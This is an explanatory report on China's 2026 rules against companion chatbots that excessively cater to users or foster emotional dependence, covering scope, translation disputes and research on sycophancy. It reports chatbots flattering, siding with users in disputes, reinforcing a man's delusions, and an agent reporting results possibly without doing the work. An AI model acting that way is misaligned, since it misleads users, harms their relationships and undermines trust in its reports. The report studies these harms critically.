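# China's 2026 rules against chatbots that excessively cater to users or foster emotional dependence

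## What China's measures are and what they require

The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法, "the Measures") are Chinese regulations for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer people ongoing emotional companionship. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other central government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to companies and people who provide such a service to the public in mainland China. These providers may not cater excessively to users, lure them into emotional dependence, or manipulate their feelings to steer their decisions. They also may not make it a goal of the service to replace users' social lives or control their minds. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 describe the Measures as China's first dedicated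 rules for such services (*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 2026).

These prohibitions protect users of every age, although much of the coverage has focused on children. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) mentions minors in its headline, and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) led with the outright ban on virtual partners and relatives, which applies only to minors. Companies may still offer AI girlfriends and boyfriends to adults if they follow the other rules, most of which refer simply to "users".

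### Companion chatbots and how developers train them

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a lasting character, such as a friend, lover, relative or confidant, and that people use more for company than for tasks. It usually runs on an ordinary large language model, the kind that also drafts emails and answers factual questions. A persona (a name, a backstory, a manner of speaking, sometimes a voice) and a memory of earlier conversations turn the model into a companion. In 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, says that long-term memory and role-setting make users feel they are talking to a real person. Many Chinese users built such characters themselves, as custom agents inside larger apps, until ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen withdrew the feature on the day the Measures took effect.

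Sixth Tone describes people who created virtual lovers modelled on television characters, and others who recreated dead relatives with customised voices and personalities. Children go to chatbots for comfort too. 钟 (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 school pupils by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60% had used AI, and nearly half turned to it when something was troubling them. (The figures are for AI generally, not for companion apps.)

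Developers train nearly all of today's chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a scoring model that predicts which reply a person would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. This makes chatbots much more helpful and polite. But people often like being agreed with, and the replies they prefer in the moment are not always accurate or good for them. So a chatbot trained this way can learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

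Engagement optimisation means designing or training a service to increase the time people spend on it, the messages they send or how often they come back. It can occur with or without sycophancy. For example, a companion character that acts hurt when the user says goodnight may well prolong the conversation without flattering the user. Cui Jingzi argues in 法治日报's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026) that businesses built around retaining users and getting them to pay tend to turn the emotional bond into a way of making money.

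### Who issued the Measures, and their legal rank

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists four agencies that issued the measures with the CAC: the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. Under Article 4, the CAC coordinates and the other agencies act within their own fields.

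The Measures are departmental rules, which rank below laws passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee and below administrative regulations issued by the State Council (the cabinet). China has no statute devoted to AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), describes a series of departmental rules and lesser documents for particular applications, under general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The Measures are a recent addition to this series, which began with recommendation algorithms in 2022. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, by 贾 and 龙 (2026), says of the draft that regulators had to rely on other statutes because there was no AI law. The penalties reflect the Measures' low rank, with fines capped at 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) where no higher law sets its own.

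The CAC, under its Chinese name 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published that draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. Several things changed before April:

- The draft covered any AI product that imitated human traits and engaged in "emotional interaction" with people. The final text adds the word "sustained" and lists exclusions, such as customer service and work assistants.
- The draft required a provider to get each user's separate consent before training a model on their conversations. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, thought this the most burdensome operating requirement and expected the CAC to soften or drop it. The CAC softened it: Article 16 now asks for separate consent only for sensitive personal information.
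- Under the draft, a human had to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm. Article 13 instead tells the provider to intervene with help and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- The draft named eight laws and regulations as its basis, beginning with the Civil Code. The final Article 1 names four, followed by "etc.", and the Civil Code is not among them. China's general rules on product liability sit in the Civil Code, so the omission is worth noticing, though the "etc." suggests that it changes little.

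### The main clauses

The Measures have 32 articles, many of them about training data, privacy, safety assessments and app stores. The provisions on catering, dependence, manipulation and engagement are few and short, and the table paraphrases them closely. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) quotes the relevant parts of Article 8 in Chinese, and 钟 does the same for the two-hour reminder in Article 18. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (シティユーワ法律事務所, 2026), by a Tokyo law firm, translates the full text into Japanese.

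| Provision | What the provider must or must not do |
|---|---|
| Article 8, item 5 | Must not excessively cater to users (过度迎合) or induce emotional dependence or addiction, harming users' real relationships with other people. |
| Article 8, item 6 | Must not use emotional manipulation (情感操纵) or similar means to induce users to make unreasonable decisions, harming their lawful rights and interests. |
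| Article 10, paragraph 2 | Must have the ability to protect privacy, warn of excessive dependence, guide users on emotional boundaries and protect mental health. Must not take as a goal of the service replacing social interaction, controlling users' minds, or inducing addiction and dependence. |
| Article 18 | Must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI and not a person. On finding signs of excessive dependence or addiction, must remind the user prominently, for example by pop-up, that the content comes from AI. Separately, must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. |
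| Article 19 | Must offer an easy way out. When a user asks to leave, by on-screen control, voice or keyword, must stop promptly and must not hold the user back by carrying on the conversation. |

English versions of item 5 differ on whether excessive catering is an offence by itself. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) puts "or" before the harm to relationships, which makes excessive catering, inducing dependence and undermining relationships three separate offences. A provider could then break the rule just by flattering users too much, whatever the effect. Latham & Watkins has "and" in the same place. Sixth Tone describes catering "in ways that" induce dependence and damage relationships, which makes both harms part of a single offence. The Japanese translation reads much the same way.

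In the Chinese, "or" (或者) joins only dependence and addiction. The damage to relationships comes after a comma, as a result of what precedes it, so the version with three separate offences looks wrong. It is less clear whether catering must be the means of inducing dependence, as Sixth Tone has it, or whether catering and inducing dependence are two acts that each count if they cause the damage. The Chinese separates them with the mark used between items in a list, which suggests two acts but doesn't settle the question.

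Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone also misstate Article 18 in English, tying the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence. The Chinese wording that 钟 gives has no such condition. Any adult who chats for two hours without a break should get the reminder, and the provider does not have to assess their state of mind first. The separate pop-up about AI-generated content does depend on a finding about the user.

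The first four items of Article 8 forbid generating certain kinds of content, such as encouragement of suicide or attempts to extract private information. Items 5 and 6, on catering and manipulation, cover what a provider does to a user, which may happen over months without a single message that a moderator would delete. Latham & Watkins advises clients to meet Article 8 by checking training data, filtering outputs and moderating content, which suits the first four items much better than items 5 and 6. As Chen Zihan explains in 法治日报's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), when each message complies but the accumulation amounts to emotional manipulation, a regulator has to look behind the output at how the interaction works, how the company designed the product and what the service is for. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* similarly observes that the target is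 emotional dependency itself, apart from anything a chatbot might say.

The Measures define the services they cover, but they do not define excessive catering, emotional dependence or emotional manipulation. Chinese regulators often leave such detail to technical standards. In 郭's report, Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, lists supporting standards among the work still to be done.

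### Extra rules for minors and older people

Article 14 bans providers from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. For any other covered service, a child under 14 needs the consent of a parent or guardian. Providers must also build a minor mode with time limits and periodic reminders of reality. They must let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. They must also identify which users are minors, switch them to minor mode and let anyone they misidentify appeal.

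In September 2026 the CAC published draft State Council provisions on children's internet use, which 金羊网's *国务院新规征求意见* (2026) reproduces. They repeat the ban on virtual relatives and partners for minors and forbid algorithmic models that induce emotional dependence in minors. If the State Council adopts the provisions, which may happen soon, they will outrank the Measures. They cover only minors, so the rules for adults would not change.

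The rules for older people are lighter. Article 15 requires a provider to guide them towards healthy use, display safety warnings prominently and respond promptly when they ask for help. Singer and Sheehan report that the December draft went further and barred AI systems from imitating an elderly user's relatives, but the final article has no such ban. Under the Measures, a company may therefore offer an 80-year-old widow a chatbot that plays her son, provided it respects the limits in the table.

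### Why the regulators acted, and what they encourage

The stated purposes of the Measures, in Article 1, are to promote the healthy development and orderly use of these services, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. A CAC official repeated the first of these when the Measures took effect, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). The same text names users' emotional dependence and information security among the growing risks. Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026) also gives growing risks as the reason for acting. By July the state news agency, Xinhua (2026), was putting dependence first, describing the rules as "aimed at curbing emotional dependency on AI-powered companion bots".

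Singer and Sheehan, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, see the Measures as the first real application to AI of the anti-addiction approach behind China's limits on minors' video game time. They note that a 2023 regulation on generative AI mentioned addiction only vaguely, and no enforcement followed. An American mother's lawsuit against the companion chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide also came up repeatedly in Chinese policy discussions. In September 2025 an influential Chinese safety framework listed addiction to and dependence on human-like AI products as a risk, and the draft Measures followed three months later.

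Chinese policy also encourages companion apps. The State Council's 2025 opinion on its "AI+" programme called for their faster development, as 董 and 汪 point out. Article 3 of the Measures encourages innovation and promises supervision that is tolerant, cautious and graded by type and level of service. Article 6 encourages providers to expand, in an orderly way, into cultural communication, care for children, companionship for the elderly and support for people with particular needs. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) interpret the rules as targeting improper manipulation of users through simulated emotion, not emotional expression itself. They describe the approach to older users as encouragement plus constraint.

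That approach is demanding for a provider. A companion for lonely old people is useful largely because it is patient, remembers them and is available every day, and those same qualities can make them depend on it.

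## Which chatbots count as sustained emotional interaction

The prohibitions in the Measures apply only to services that meet the definition in Article 2. In the Japanese translation, the article's first paragraph applies the Measures to anyone who uses AI to offer the public in mainland China a service of sustained emotional interaction that simulates a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication. The second paragraph lists care, company and support, by text, image, audio or video, as examples of emotional interaction. The third excludes customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education, scientific research and similar services, but only if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction.

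### The elements of the definition

The chatbot must imitate a "natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company, but it need not imitate a particular individual. Companion developers give a model a persona and a memory, and they use reinforcement learning on feedback to keep the character consistent, as Xin Yanyan of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance explains in an interview that Fudan University republished. Developers of general assistants do much of this too, so the requirement probably excludes few chatbots. It does exclude tools that don't try to talk like a person. *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Geopolitechs' commentary on the December draft, gives speech-to-text and image generation as examples. The requirement may also exclude a virtual pet that only purrs, even if its owner becomes attached to it.

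The service must offer emotional interaction, which is hard to define. In 每经网's *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, asks how far an exchange has to go before it counts as emotional interaction, given that people understand "emotion" differently. The examples in Article 2 help only a little, since a coding assistant that tells a frustrated programmer not to worry is also offering support of a kind.

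The word "sustained" settles many such cases. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues call continuity the key to distinguishing long-term emotional companionship, which counts, from a one-off customer service conversation, which doesn't. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China Newsweek (*“擦边”，一夜终结*, 2026) that the Measures mainly concern AI companions and similar services, which fits this reading. But the Measures set no minimum number of days, sessions or messages. The two-hour reminder in Article 18 doesn't help define "sustained", because it concerns a single sitting and applies only to services that already meet the definition.

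Finally, the provider must offer the service to the public in mainland China. The draft had the same requirement, and 贾 and 龙 noted that the provider could be a company or an individual, inside China or abroad. According to Geopolitechs, the rules don't cover tools a company uses internally or products for overseas users. They presumably also don't cover a companion that someone runs on their own computer for their own use.

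Strictly speaking, the list of exclusions adds nothing except reassurance, because a service without sustained emotional interaction would fail the definition anyway. A work assistant is not exempt just for being a work assistant. In 科技日报, Sang Jitao reasons from the type of product that customer service, work assistants and similar tools are outside the rules because they don't involve sustained emotional interaction, whereas companion and role-playing agents are inside. This generalisation about how people use these tools is true of most of them, but under Article 2 it has to be true of the particular service. Sang also thinks that the two kinds of agent need to be separated more clearly.

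### What the final text removed from scope

The CAC narrowed the definition considerably between December and April. The table compares the two versions.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI simulates | Human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication style | The same, of a "natural person" |
| Type of interaction | Emotional | Sustained and emotional, with care, company and support as examples |
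| What the rules apply to | Products or services | Services |
| Exclusions | None listed | Five named types "and the like", if they involve no sustained emotional interaction |
| Definition of a provider | Organisations and individuals that use AI to provide these services | None |

The draft arguably covered any chatbot that responded to someone's feelings in a humanlike way, even once. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) interpreted the draft as covering personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots as well as AI companions. Singer and Sheehan warned of new burdens for both companion and chatbot makers. Geopolitechs was unsure whether ordinary text chatbots were covered, and 贾 and 龙 asked whether purely factual conversations were.

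The final text clearly excludes factual conversations, customer service bots that apologise warmly, and assistants that console somebody now and then. It doesn't exclude general assistants as a class, though. The CAC added a test of how long the emotional interaction goes on, so the same general assistant can qualify for one user but not for another.

### Borderline cases

A bank's chatbot might offer a few kind words to a man closing his late wife's account. The Measures don't cover the bank, because the exchange is emotional but not sustained. They do cover a companion app, even for a user's first and only message, because Article 2 classifies services rather than individual replies.

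A writing assistant that somebody starts talking to every night about a divorce is much harder to classify. Just Security discusses this kind of case, in which a tool not built as a companion becomes one, and finds no clean way to classify it. The interaction is both emotional and continuous, so the answer depends on whether a regulator should judge the service by how the company built it or by how people use it. The exclusion depends on whether a service involves sustained emotional interaction, which favours judging it by use. But Article 22 requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment when it launches a covered service or adds covered features, and a provider can only do that if it knows in advance that the definition applies. Judging by use also requires deciding how many users must confide in a tool before it is covered, and the Measures give no threshold. One user in a million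 can hardly bring a whole writing tool under the Measures, while one in five probably should.

General assistants with long-term memory are the most important borderline case because so many people use them. Memory makes the interaction sustained, so whether they count depends on whether it is also emotional. Remembering that a user prefers short answers is not emotional. But one woman told China Newsweek how surprised and pleased she was when her AI lover suggested crayfish for lunch, a week after she had mentioned loving them. She doubted that a living person would have remembered. A general assistant with a good memory can do the same. Ma Yufei writes in 法治日报 that long-term memory lets a system accumulate a user's preferences, private details and emotional weaknesses, which improves the service but also makes manipulation possible.

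Sorting the messages by topic wouldn't be enough either. Another woman in the China Newsweek report asked her companion about her health, her money, and whether to buy a bottle of water before an exam. Most of those messages would look like ordinary requests for advice, even though she had come to see the companion as an important part of her life. Article 2 doesn't settle how to treat an assistant that people use this way.

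A language-tutoring chatbot with a name and a personality simulates a person, and a student may talk to it daily for a year. Whether the Measures cover it therefore depends on whether the interaction is emotional. Ordinary encouragement about grammar should leave it within the exclusion for education. A tutor that tells the student it missed them, and asks about their loneliness between exercises, looks more like a companion chatbot. Geopolitechs suggested judging tutors by the purpose of the interaction, the designers' intent and the depth of the relationship. These criteria are sensible, but Article 2 doesn't include them.

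Chatbots modelled on the dead are the clearest of these cases. The Paper's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026) describes a woman who created an agent of her late grandfather in Doubao. She entered his character and habits and paid someone on the shopping site Taobao to clone his voice from old recordings. Another woman told an agent only that it was her father, that he had died in a road accident in 2015, and that he called her by her childhood name. It greeted her by that name, and she cried at her desk. She later told it about her flat, her marriage and her child, as achievements she wanted to report to her father.

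Her case shows that a service can fall under the Measures with very little simulation. It used no voice, photograph or description of his character, but still offered her the ongoing company of a humanlike father. This is lawful for an adult, because the ban on virtual relatives applies only to minors. Companies that copy a real person's face or voice may face further rules. 段, 王 and colleagues describe a separate CAC draft on "digital virtual humans", published in April 2026, which covers consent to the use of a person's likeness and the protection of the dead. They explain that this draft deals with whose identity an AI takes on, while the Measures deal with how it interacts with people.

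### Dong and Wang's criticism of the definitions

董 and 汪 (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, of Xiamen University) find "emotional interaction" too abstract to apply. They worry mainly about a scope that is too wide. If regulators sweep in low-risk tools that merely answer questions, companies pay more to comply and officials have less time for the services that do foster dependence. Dong and Wang propose four signs of a lasting emotional relationship:

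- The system has repeated, continuous exchanges with the same user.
- It adapts its replies to that user's history and preferences.
- Its replies go beyond the task, to comforting the user or keeping up the relationship.
- Its main function is to build something like a human relationship, and not to get a task done.

They do not require all four, but they do not specify how many are enough. An assistant with long-term memory that a user confides in every night shows the first three.

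They would then rewrite Article 2 to cover services whose "main function or characteristic" is to build, maintain or strengthen a lasting emotional relationship. They would add a list of typical examples, including AI pets, virtual idols, non-medical emotional counselling, and simulated relatives, teachers or colleagues. They would also list exclusions, including tools that companies set up for a particular task, such as customer service or explaining school subjects.

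The rewrite would give companies more certainty, and it would probably exclude the writing assistant, since its main function is writing. That is a serious drawback if the aim is to protect people from dependence, because someone who talks to the assistant every night is no less dependent just because it is a writing tool. Dong and Wang's lists also conflict over the language tutor, because they include simulating a teacher but exclude explaining a subject. New York's law, as they describe it, has a similar weakness. It excludes systems that a company designs and markets mainly for productivity or research, so its coverage depends heavily on how the company presents its product.

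Their other complaint is about who has to comply. The draft defined "provider" loosely, and the final text does not define it. A companion app often runs on a model that another company trained. Article 11 sets rules for providers that carry out pre-training, which suggests that the duties could apply to the company that made the model, but Article 2 refers to offering a service to the public. Ma asks the same question about all the companies involved, including those that make the base model, fine-tune it, run the service or manufacture the devices.

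Dong and Wang would separate direct providers, which deal with users, from indirect providers, which supply models or other key technology. The direct provider would carry most of the responsibility, because it designs the product and profits when users stay longer. An indirect provider that had no way of knowing its technology was used in a companion app would have only general duties, such as using lawful training data and maintaining basic security. If it knew or should have known, and kept supplying the technology without reasonable limits, it would be liable to the extent of its fault. Indirect providers would also have to prohibit emotional manipulation in their terms of service and restrict or cut off customers whose apps posed significant risks.

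Dividing responsibility by knowledge and control seems fair for most harms but works less well for flattery. If the base model learned to flatter people during its original training, the app developer may be able to correct the fault only partly, while the company best placed to fix it may not have known that anyone was building a companion chatbot.

### General assistants and the catering clause

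Article 8 governs the provision of anthropomorphic interaction services, so its clause on excessive catering applies only to services that meet the definition in Article 2, with no weaker version for other chatbots. A sycophantic general assistant outside that definition is not covered, even if it runs on the same model as a companion app and gives an identical flattering reply. It would still be subject to the 2023 regulation, which Latham & Watkins call the broader Generative AI Regulation, but that regulation mentions addiction only vaguely.

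One of the cases Dong and Wang use to show the danger of catering involves ChatGPT, a general assistant. A lawsuit filed in California in December 2025 alleges that it reinforced a 56-year-old man's paranoid delusions over a long period, before a murder-suicide in which he and his mother died. If an assistant in China did the same, the catering clause would apply only if regulators considered how people actually used it, not just what the company set out to build.

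The companies seem to be relying on the narrower reading. ByteDance and Alibaba removed custom agents but left their general assistants running. Those assistants had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, respectively, as of March 2026, according to Just Security. A company could remove personas, which are easy for a regulator to spot, while keeping the memory and flattery that made people attached to them.

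## Excessive catering to users, and how it relates to sycophancy

A regulator would have to prove something different under each competing translation of item 5 of Article 8, and a companion chatbot would violate the rule by flattery alone under only one of them.

### What a regulator would have to prove

| Reading | Where it comes from | What a regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate offences | Economic Information Daily, with "or" | Excessive catering is enough |
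| Catering plus either harm | Just Security, with "in ways that" before the two harms and "or" between them | Excessive catering, and that it led either to dependence or addiction, or to damaged relationships |
| Either act plus damaged relationships | The Chinese punctuation | Excessive catering or the inducing of dependence, and that this damaged relationships |
| All three together | Latham & Watkins, Sixth Tone and the Japanese translation | Excessive catering, dependence or addiction, and damaged relationships |

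The first reading would be by far the easiest to enforce, because an inspector would only need to read a sample of conversations and conclude that the chatbot panders to people. The other readings all require evidence about what happened to the users, which conversations rarely contain. A survey showing that heavy users have few friends wouldn't be enough, since people with few friends may be more likely to download companion apps. A provider could test whether the chatbot affects users' relationships by giving some randomly chosen users a less agreeable version of the character for a few months, then asking them and the other users about their friends and families. A regulator could hardly run that experiment without the provider's help.

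The wording of the neighbouring items counts against the first reading. Item 6, on manipulation, has the same structure as item 5. It names a method, what the method induces and, after a comma, the damage (损害) to users' lawful rights and interests. If the damage in item 5 were a separate offence, the damage in item 6 should be one too, and item 6 would then forbid harming users' lawful interests by any method. Item 4 forbids content that "may" affect minors' health, but item 5 contains no "may", so a regulator probably has to show that damage has already happened, not just that there is a risk of it.

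The drafting history supports the same reading. The December draft did not mention excessive catering. It banned services that damage social relationships, in the same item as false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour. In the final text, the CAC added catering and tied the damage to it, so the rule now bans particular ways of damaging relationships instead of any service that damages them. The addition also suggests that the CAC wanted catering to be treated separately from dependence, because the draft already forbade providers to make dependence a design goal.

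The third reading therefore seems the most likely, though the fourth is almost as likely. 段, 王 and colleagues describe inducement through human likeness as the core risk that the Measures address, which would make catering important mainly as a way of luring people into dependence. Suppose a companion chatbot praises a lonely man's cooking every evening. On the third reading, the praise alone doesn't break item 5. But the chatbot does break it if it persuades him that his sister is against him and he stops speaking to her, even if he could easily give up the app. On the fourth reading, the provider could defend itself by showing that he wasn't dependent.

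### Which kinds of sycophancy the clause covers

迎合 is an everyday verb that means going along with what somebody wants in order to please them. It has no technical definition, but people in the Chinese AI industry use it for sycophancy. In a report by the business news outlet 第一财经 (2026), *顺着说、假装做，大模型“讨好型人格”成智能体时代新挑战*, the investor Guo Tao uses the Measures' phrase, 过度迎合, for models that please people too much. Sun Bowen, a researcher at Ant's AI safety laboratory, adds that agents also cater to users in the results they report. He once built an agent that gave him the weather, possibly without calling the weather service.

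Researchers have not agreed on one meaning for sycophancy either. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a paper on evaluating excessive praise, cites an expert survey by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues whose title calls sycophancy "a fragmented construct". The term covers several kinds of behaviour, and item 5 probably does not treat them all the same way.

Factual sycophancy means agreeing with a claim because the user made it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who states that Nice is the capital of France. Most early research on sycophancy measured only this kind, partly because it is easy to check. Item 5 hardly covers it, since agreeing with an error like this doesn't damage anyone's relationships. Claims about other people are an exception. If a chatbot accepts a man's unfounded belief that his wife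 is poisoning him, for example, that factual error could end his marriage.

Social sycophancy, a term that Cheng and colleagues introduced, means affirming the user's actions, point of view or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting what the user wrote. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it disagrees with the statement but still tells the person what they hoped to hear. This is the kind of sycophancy that the clause most plausibly covers. People bring quarrels with partners, parents and colleagues to companion chatbots, and a chatbot that always takes their side can easily make the quarrels worse.

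Flattery is excessive praise of the user or their work. 第一财经's reporter gave the same news article to several chatbots in separate conversations, once as the reporter's own work and once as a hated colleague's, and asked for a score out of ten. DeepSeek, Doubao and ChatGPT all gave the article a lower score when it was presented as the colleague's, DeepSeek by 2.3 points. This was one informal trial with one article, but it shows that pleasing the user can affect a chatbot's judgement as well as its tone. The gap could also come from marking the colleague down, which is another way of pleasing the user. Inflated praise for an article has little effect on anyone's relationships, so it would matter under item 5 mainly if a person came to depend on it or began to find their friends disappointing by comparison.

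Ordinary warmth should be outside the clause, because the Measures permit services that offer care and company, and even encourage some of them. A chatbot can also be warm without agreeing with the user, for example by gently telling them that they owe their brother an apology.

Role-play that the user has asked for is harder to judge. In their commentary *警惕AI陪伴成为情绪刚需* (2026), Liu Shuliang and Chen Xi, who teach at the Communication University of China, compare companion chat to a novel in dialogue, of which the user writes half and the AI writes the rest. If a woman writes a character who adores her, the adoration is part of the story she chose, and it would be odd to count each loving line as catering. But Liu and Chen also describe the character as tireless and always centred on the user, giving instant affirmation with no need to wait or compromise. The same woman may also ask the character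 whether she should leave her husband, and his answer is then advice about her life, even though a fictional character gives it. A sensible regulator would leave the fiction alone and apply the clause to the advice, though item 5 contains no exception for role-play.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment and epistemic integrity, or roughly between getting on with people and being truthful with them. This description fits factual and social sycophancy well. The boundary in item 5 depends instead on what happens to the user's relationships, so a chatbot could flatter dishonestly without breaking the rule.

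### How preference training produces sycophancy

Training on human preferences can make a chatbot cater excessively to users even if the developer does not intend it. A mild bias among the raters can be enough, and the mechanism can be explained mathematically.

The scoring model that learns from the raters' choices is called a reward model. In the standard formula, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

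When the developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model it started as. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the chatbot chase the score harder. If this adjustment runs to completion, the result has a simple form. For any two kinds of reply:

new odds = old odds × exp(gap / β)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot can give either a flattering reply or a candid one that is otherwise equally good, and that raters prefer the flattering reply 62% of the time. The corresponding reward gap is the natural logarithm of 0.62/0.38, or about 0.5. Before training, the chatbot flatters 20% of the time, so the odds of flattery are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With β at 0.25, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. The new odds are about 1.85, so the chatbot now flatters about 65% of the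 time.

The raters preferred flattery only mildly, choosing the candid reply in 38% of comparisons, but this preference more than tripled the chatbot's rate of flattery. The rate also depends heavily on β, which is lower when the developer optimises harder. The chatbot would flatter about 40% of the time at a β of 0.5 and about 97% at 0.1, so harder optimisation can turn a mild preference among raters into near-constant flattery.

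The same formula can reduce flattery. If the raters had preferred the candid reply 62% of the time, the rate would have fallen from 20% to about 3%. A provider can therefore influence the result by choosing different raters, telling them to mark down empty praise, or adding other goals to the score. In the 第一财经 report, Sun recommends rewarding objectivity and real completion of tasks alongside user satisfaction, and adding training examples in which the model admits failure or declines to draw a conclusion from weak evidence.

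Real training is messier than the example because replies differ in many ways at once, reward models make mistakes, and developers usually stop before the optimisation is complete. But there is good support for the central assumption that people tend to prefer the flattering reply. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and reported being 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. In China, a 中国青年报 survey (2026) found that more than 70% of respondents had been pleasantly coaxed by AI (*超七成受访者曾被AI“哄”得很舒服*), though this doesn't show that they would choose coaxing over candour.

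The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days after users complained of constant flattery. The company explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update was an extreme case of an existing tendency. Cheng and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 already affirmed users far more readily than other people did.

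A companion app's provider or user can make a character more catering without any training, just by writing instructions for it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues made GPT-4o sycophantic by telling it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". It then endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do by default. Such instructions are easier for a regulator to check than a reward model, which nobody can read for signs of flattery. An inspector can ask for the instructions and see whether they tell the character always to take the user's side.

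### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng and colleagues published the fullest study of social sycophancy as a preprint in October 2025 and then, with a further experiment, in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. Four were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other seven, including two from China, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B, were open-weight models, meaning anyone can download them.

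The researchers used three sets of messages:

- **Requests for advice.** These were 3,027 open-ended personal questions, each with a reply from a newspaper columnist or a Reddit user. People endorsed the asker's action in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher on average. (The paper charts this as a difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points.)
- **Disputes where the poster was at fault.** These were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum on which people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every one the top reply blamed the poster. The models nevertheless took the poster's side in 51% of cases.
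- **Harmful actions.** These were 6,560 statements about things like lying to someone or forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47%.

One poster asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply said that the lack of bins meant people should take their rubbish home. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o's reply called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. The Decoder also reports that even the least sycophantic of the models validated users far more often than people did.

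The figures have limitations. For the advice questions and the harmful actions, the researchers counted only replies that clearly took a side. The median model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 advice questions, though counting the vaguer replies in other ways did not change the overall pattern. The human comparison is also imperfect, because strangers on Reddit are often blunter than friends, and the researchers note that their replies probably reflect American norms. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

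### What one conversation can do

The three experiments, with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States, come closer to item 5 because they measured how people felt about someone they had quarrelled with. In each, some participants got sycophantic replies and others were told they were in the wrong. The table gives the difference between the two groups.

| Experiment | What participants did | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
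|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone (804 people) | Read about a dispute and a reply that was either warm and human-like or neutral | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the source (801 people) | Read a reply that supposedly came from a person or from an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute (800 people) | Discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds | 25% higher | 10% lower |

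The third experiment is the most relevant because the conflicts were real. After a single conversation, people whose chatbot had sided with them were less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This effect is modest, but a companion chatbot may have such conversations with the same person every night.

This is close to what a regulator needs under the third reading of item 5, which is evidence of catering that harms a relationship without dependence as an intermediate step. It isn't proof, because the participants only reported what they intended to do, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone lost a friend. The "dependence" in the paper's title is also milder than the emotional dependence in the Measures, since it is based on trust in the model and a stated willingness to use it again.

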